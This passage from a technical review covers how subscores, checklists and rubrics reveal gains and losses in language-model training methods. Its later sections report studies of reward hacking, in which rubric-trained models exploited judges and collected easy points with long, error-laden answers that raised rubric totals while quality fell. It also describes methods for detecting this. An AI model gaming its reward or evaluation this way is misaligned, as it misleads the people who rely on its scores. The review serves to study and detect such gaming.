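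Language model evaluations routinely report subscores. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks, recorded them in 363 of 454 cases. But no published work seems to apply Haberman's test to a language model's skill or checklist subscores. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) uses PRMSE, but to check how well a model's grades predict the true quality of students' work.

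The closest study, *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026), tests whether the eight subject scores on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, measure different abilities. For 29 models, subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of right and wrong answers. In simulations with only one underlying ability, they explained 3.1% on average, and a figure above 4.2% would have counted as evidence of separate abilities. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't justify separate claims about what models can do. Their simulations show that the study would have detected clearly distinct abilities but could have missed small differences.

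Instruction following may be more distinct from other skills than academic subjects are from one another. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) estimates how many independent signals a set of scores contains. It finds only 1.1 in the scores for the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the six benchmarks on a public leaderboard, IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, overlapped least with the rest.

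Such overlap depends on what is in the sample, as with HelpSteer's near-duplicate ratings. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about +0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selection of 188. Even if format scores rise and fall with total scores across a leaderboard, two copies of one model can differ only in format, as A and B do. Haberman's test would be more informative if it were applied to many versions of the same base model, trained in different ways.

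### What to decide before seeing the results

The number of prompts is the most expensive decision. Miller's formula for it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the paired differences between prompts and δ is the smallest gain worth detecting. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. In the example, the paired differences have a standard deviation of about 35 points for format and 25.5 for the pooled score. Detecting the 8-point format gain takes about 150 prompts, or 270 with the threshold for 12 skills. Detecting the 2-point pooled gain takes about 1,275. With only 500 prompts, the pooled test would miss that gain more often than not.

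Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gain takes 969. The example uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference between two scores, but the correct value is 1/12, because each score has a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5. With that correction, about 730 questions would be enough.

Before grading the final answers, the developer should also write down:

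- the main test, such as "method B raises the format subscore", and exactly which items belong to that subscore;
- the other subscores to examine, and the correction for testing them;
- the largest loss on other items that would be acceptable;
- the judge's version and instructions, and the rule for combining verdicts;
- the number of training runs per method and of answers per prompt.

A pilot on separate prompts can supply the variance and the correlations. A null test is also worth running, and *A Calibrated Instrument* does this by comparing two samples from the same model. For training methods, the equivalent is to train with method A twice, using different seeds, and analyze the second run as if it were a new method. If the second run appears to beat the first with a z of 3, the standard errors are probably too small, and a similar result for method B would be little evidence that B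 is better than A.

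## What split scores have shown about particular training methods

Published comparisons of training methods have found gains and losses in split scores that were not visible in an overall score. In two 2026 studies, however, a checklist total rose while overall judgments showed that the answers had got worse.

### Training on checklists

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with checklists for 130,000 prompts. A larger Qwen model wrote each checklist after seeing answers of varying quality, then scored two new answers to the prompt from 0 to 100 on each item. If a program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, the researchers averaged the program's result with the larger model's score. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred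 one in a training pair.

The researchers also trained the same model on preferences from four other sources. For one, the larger Qwen model gave overall scores, and for another it rated four general qualities. The other two were the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM.

In the table, IFEval shows the share of prompts where a program finds that the answer meets every constraint. The loose version tidies the answer slightly before checking it. InFoBench and FollowBench show the share of requirements that the answers meet. ArenaHard and AlpacaEval show how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's, adjusted for style or length.

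| Trained on | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Overall scores | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Four qualities | 69.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
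| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |

Only checklist training raised every score. Skywork won both preference benchmarks but made the model worse at satisfying FollowBench's constraints. A developer who looked only at the preference benchmarks would have chosen Skywork and missed the decline. Checklists did not consistently outperform reward models on the preference benchmarks, although the survey by Chen and colleagues cites this study as evidence that they consistently do.

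The 6.0-point gain on InFoBench is more convincing than the 2.3-point gain on loose IFEval. If we assume the same correlations as in the previous section, the standard error is about 1.2 points for the InFoBench gain and about 1.9 for the IFEval gain, so the IFEval gain could easily be due to chance.

FollowBench also groups its prompts by type of constraint. This table shows the share of answers that satisfied all their constraints.

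| Constraint | Before training | Checklists | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 60.0 | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| Style | 87.3 | 90.7 | 88.0 |
| Situation | 78.1 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Content | 60.0 | 66.4 | 52.8 |

Content constraints limit what an answer should cover, such as requiring a forecast of interest rates to consider inflation. Training with Skywork slightly improved format and style but made content worse. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists teach a model to attend to the whole instruction. Every content score in the paper is a multiple of 0.8, so the scores are probably based on only 125 answers. Skywork's loss of 7.2 points would then be nine answers. The gap of 13.6 points between the Skywork-trained and checklist-trained models is stronger evidence.

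The larger Qwen model produced both the checklist scores and the overall scores, yet training on the checklist scores led to an InFoBench score 8 points higher than training on the overall scores. This shows that the checklists made a better reward, but not whether the benefit came from splitting the judgment or from the content of the items.

### Two models with the same average

Safety training can produce a trade-off that an average score hides. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced Just-Eval, a test with 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on each of five aspects, and ChatGPT rated answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety.

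The researchers tested whether a good prompt could replace tuning. Their method, URIAL, gives an untuned model general instructions and a few example answers in the style of a polite assistant. The table compares URIAL with two tuned models, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. All three use Llama 2 7B as their base. Both tuned models were trained on example answers, and Llama 2 Chat was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

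| Aspect | Vicuna | Llama 2 Chat | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.43 | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.08 |
| Clarity | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.81 | 4.79 |
| Factuality | 4.33 | 4.26 | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Depth | 4.04 | 3.91 | 3.88 | 3.68 |
| Engagement | 4.51 | 4.70 | 4.65 | 4.61 |
| Safety | 4.60 | 5.00 | 4.29 | 4.97 |
| **Mean** | **4.46** | **4.47** | **4.33** | **4.37** |

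Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat have almost the same mean score, but Vicuna scores 0.33 points higher on helpfulness and Llama 2 Chat scores 0.40 points higher on safety. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error would be about 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety.

Using eight examples with URIAL instead of three, including a new one about safety, raised the safety score by 0.68 but lowered the other five scores. The mean rose by only 0.04, so readers could not have seen the gain in safety or the drops elsewhere from the mean alone.

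For another base model, Mistral 7B, the mean was enough to choose between the methods, because URIAL with three examples beat the official tuned version on all six aspects, with a mean of 4.63 against 4.44. All of these models are now obsolete.

### Rubrics as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the model was trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, with GPT-4o Mini as the judge throughout.

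| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

HealthBench's total score was enough to show that rubrics helped. But giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added only another 4.2. For the rubric rewards in this table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, much as in WildBench, so these weren't split scores either. In the main experiments, single scores did better overall than adding up separate verdicts.

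*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with one that rewards each step of a mathematical solution separately. Rewarding each step gave an 8-billion-parameter model 3.57 points higher average accuracy, so an overall score would have been enough to show which method was better. Separate measures on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, help explain the gain. The share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, and the share in which the model kept revising its work in a loop fell from 48.1% to 26.5%.

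### When the checklist score rises and the answers get worse

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with those of the untrained model. In the medical run with the more accurate training judge, the three preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

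The judges without rubrics also rated five qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The damage showed up in an overall judgment but not in the rubric total. The subscores showed that the model had learned to write longer answers that covered more points and contained more errors. A halo effect can't explain the whole pattern, because completeness rose while the other subscores all fell. But the judges' annoyance at the length may have lowered some of the other ratings.

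Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on items that rewarded answers for including something, and 8.6% was on items that checked for errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of the first kind that answers satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5% and lowered the share of the second kind from 51.6% to 49.6%. With those weights, the gain adds about 13 points to the total score and the loss subtracts less than 0.2.

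*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes the same weakness in rubrics written before training. For a question about detecting carbon dioxide, one item gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, whatever errors the rest of the answer contains. The paper proposes comparing new answers during training and adding items for the problems the comparisons reveal. This may improve the reward, but measuring progress still requires a fixed list.

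*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether how items are combined contributes to the problem. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria: those written for each conversation, and physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge for both.

| Training | Conversation criteria | Consensus criteria |
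|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Items judged separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same items in groups, each counted only if all its items pass | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| The same items, judged together with one score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric, the paper's method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary rubric training raised the first score by 5.5 points and more than halved the second. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

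Adding up the scores for individual items rewards a model for collecting easy points. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about the same change as a harmless paraphrase caused. ProRubric rewrites the items as a few broader requirements, each with a condition that makes it fail. However, giving a single score for the whole original list worked just as well, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' results.

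An older method, training on example answers released with the rubrics, also did well on the two sets of criteria. It raised the consensus score to 66.3 and matched ProRubric on the conversation criteria. However, it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points, compared with 0.1 for ProRubric. A developer who cares mainly about consultations might reasonably accept that loss.

### When training and testing share a standard

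If the same rubric serves as both reward and test, a higher score may mean only that the model has learned to satisfy that rubric. The same problem arises when one model writes both sets of items or judges both training and testing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

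Suppose a judge gives 0.5 extra points to any answer that ends with a confident summary, and training raises the share of such answers from 20% to 80%. The average score rises by 0.3 even if the answers are no better. Repeating the test with the same judge will show the same gain, and testing more prompts will make it look more certain.

To find out where a gain comes from, a developer can change one part of the test at a time.

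| Change to the test | What it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another judge, same items | The model exploits the first judge's mistakes | A panel came to reject 65% of newly passed medical items and 75% of science ones (Mahmoud and colleagues) |
| Other items, same judge | The items miss something important | One score rose by 5.5 points and another fell by 28.1 (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) |
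| No rubric | The rubric as a whole misses something | The judges' preference reversed (Mahmoud and colleagues) |
| Questions with known answers | The gain depends on having a judge | Multiple-choice accuracy also rose (Gunjal and colleagues) |

The figures of 65% and 75% come from runs in which GPT-4o Mini was the training judge. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the items GPT-4o Mini had newly marked as satisfied. At first, all three panel judges rejected 39% of these items in medicine and 63% in science, and both shares then rose. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects. Before training, GPT-4o Mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can be a poor guide to its accuracy on answers from a model trained on that judge's scores.

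*Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends grading the model with two judges throughout training. If one judge is stricter by a constant amount, the two scores still rise and fall together. If the score from the judge used for training rises while the other score falls, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. But the second judge can also be wrong. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared science answers without a rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the untrained model's answers 90% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them 1% of the time.

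Training and testing a model on the same standard doesn't always give it a large advantage. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on HealthBench's own human-written rubrics and tested it on new prompts from the same benchmark. It scored 34.8%, no better than the 35.9% scored by a model trained on model-written rubrics. They used GPT-4o Mini as the judge in both training and testing, so this comparison can't detect bias in the judge. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, avoids this problem because it is multiple-choice. On that test, rubric training improved accuracy by up to 7% in relative terms over training on plain overall scores.

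Human raters would be the best check where no answer key exists. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel's verdicts on individual items agreed with experts' about as well as experts agree with one another. But they didn't have people compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. Physicians could compare a few hundred pairs without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer.

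### Telling the best answers apart

A rubric can separate bad answers from good ones but still give good and excellent answers the same score. Just-Eval's clarity rubric comes close to doing this, with every model in the table above scoring between 4.79 and 4.85 out of 5.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why this matters for training. In theory, reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to

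e^(score/β)

where a smaller β lets training move the model further from where it started. Suppose the untrained model's answers have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of them will supply 63% of the trained model's answers. Mistakes in ranking that top tenth therefore do far more harm than mistakes in ranking the worst answers. The formal result covers scores that put answers in the wrong order. Ties should do less damage, since they only fail to favor the better answer.

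The researchers then tested ways to make rubrics better at distinguishing between answers. They had GPT-4.1 compare strong answers to the same prompt and add rubric items for the differences. The table shows how often the resulting 8-billion-parameter models beat Qwen3-8B, and their HealthBench scores.

| Rubric based on | Wins, general prompts | Wins, health prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
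| The prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of great answers from more varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to pick the winners, so that the training standard and the test would match. The win rates therefore show only how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences. The rubrics based on great answers also did better on HealthBench, which is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria.

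Adding up verdicts also creates ties. Ten equally weighted yes/no items have 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts but only 11 possible totals. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole pattern to estimate an answer's quality, and reports a gain of 1.7 points over a standard training method. Its model assumes that all the items reflect the same quality, so it doesn't suit a developer who wants to score different qualities separately.

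Requiring every item to pass can create even more ties. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all of a prompt's requirements into one, about two-thirds of the groups of answers sampled during training had the same reward for every answer. The training method relies on reward differences within each group, so these groups provided no training signal.

Scores can also bunch together because the models are equally good. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) suggests checking for this by redesigning the rubric and rescoring the same models. If the gap between them widens, the old rubric was probably too coarse. In a role-play test of two successive Kimi models, a redesign widened the gap from 26% to 30% of the scale. The raw gap grew 2.3-fold, mainly because the new scale ran from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 5.

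*Rubricon* (2026) recommends that a rubric have *headroom*, meaning it can still separate better answers from worse ones as models improve. It also recommends leaving out basic items every current model passes. Omitting these items, like Prosa's filter for trivial items, could hide the loss of a quality that a model had before training. Such losses occurred in the medical studies above.
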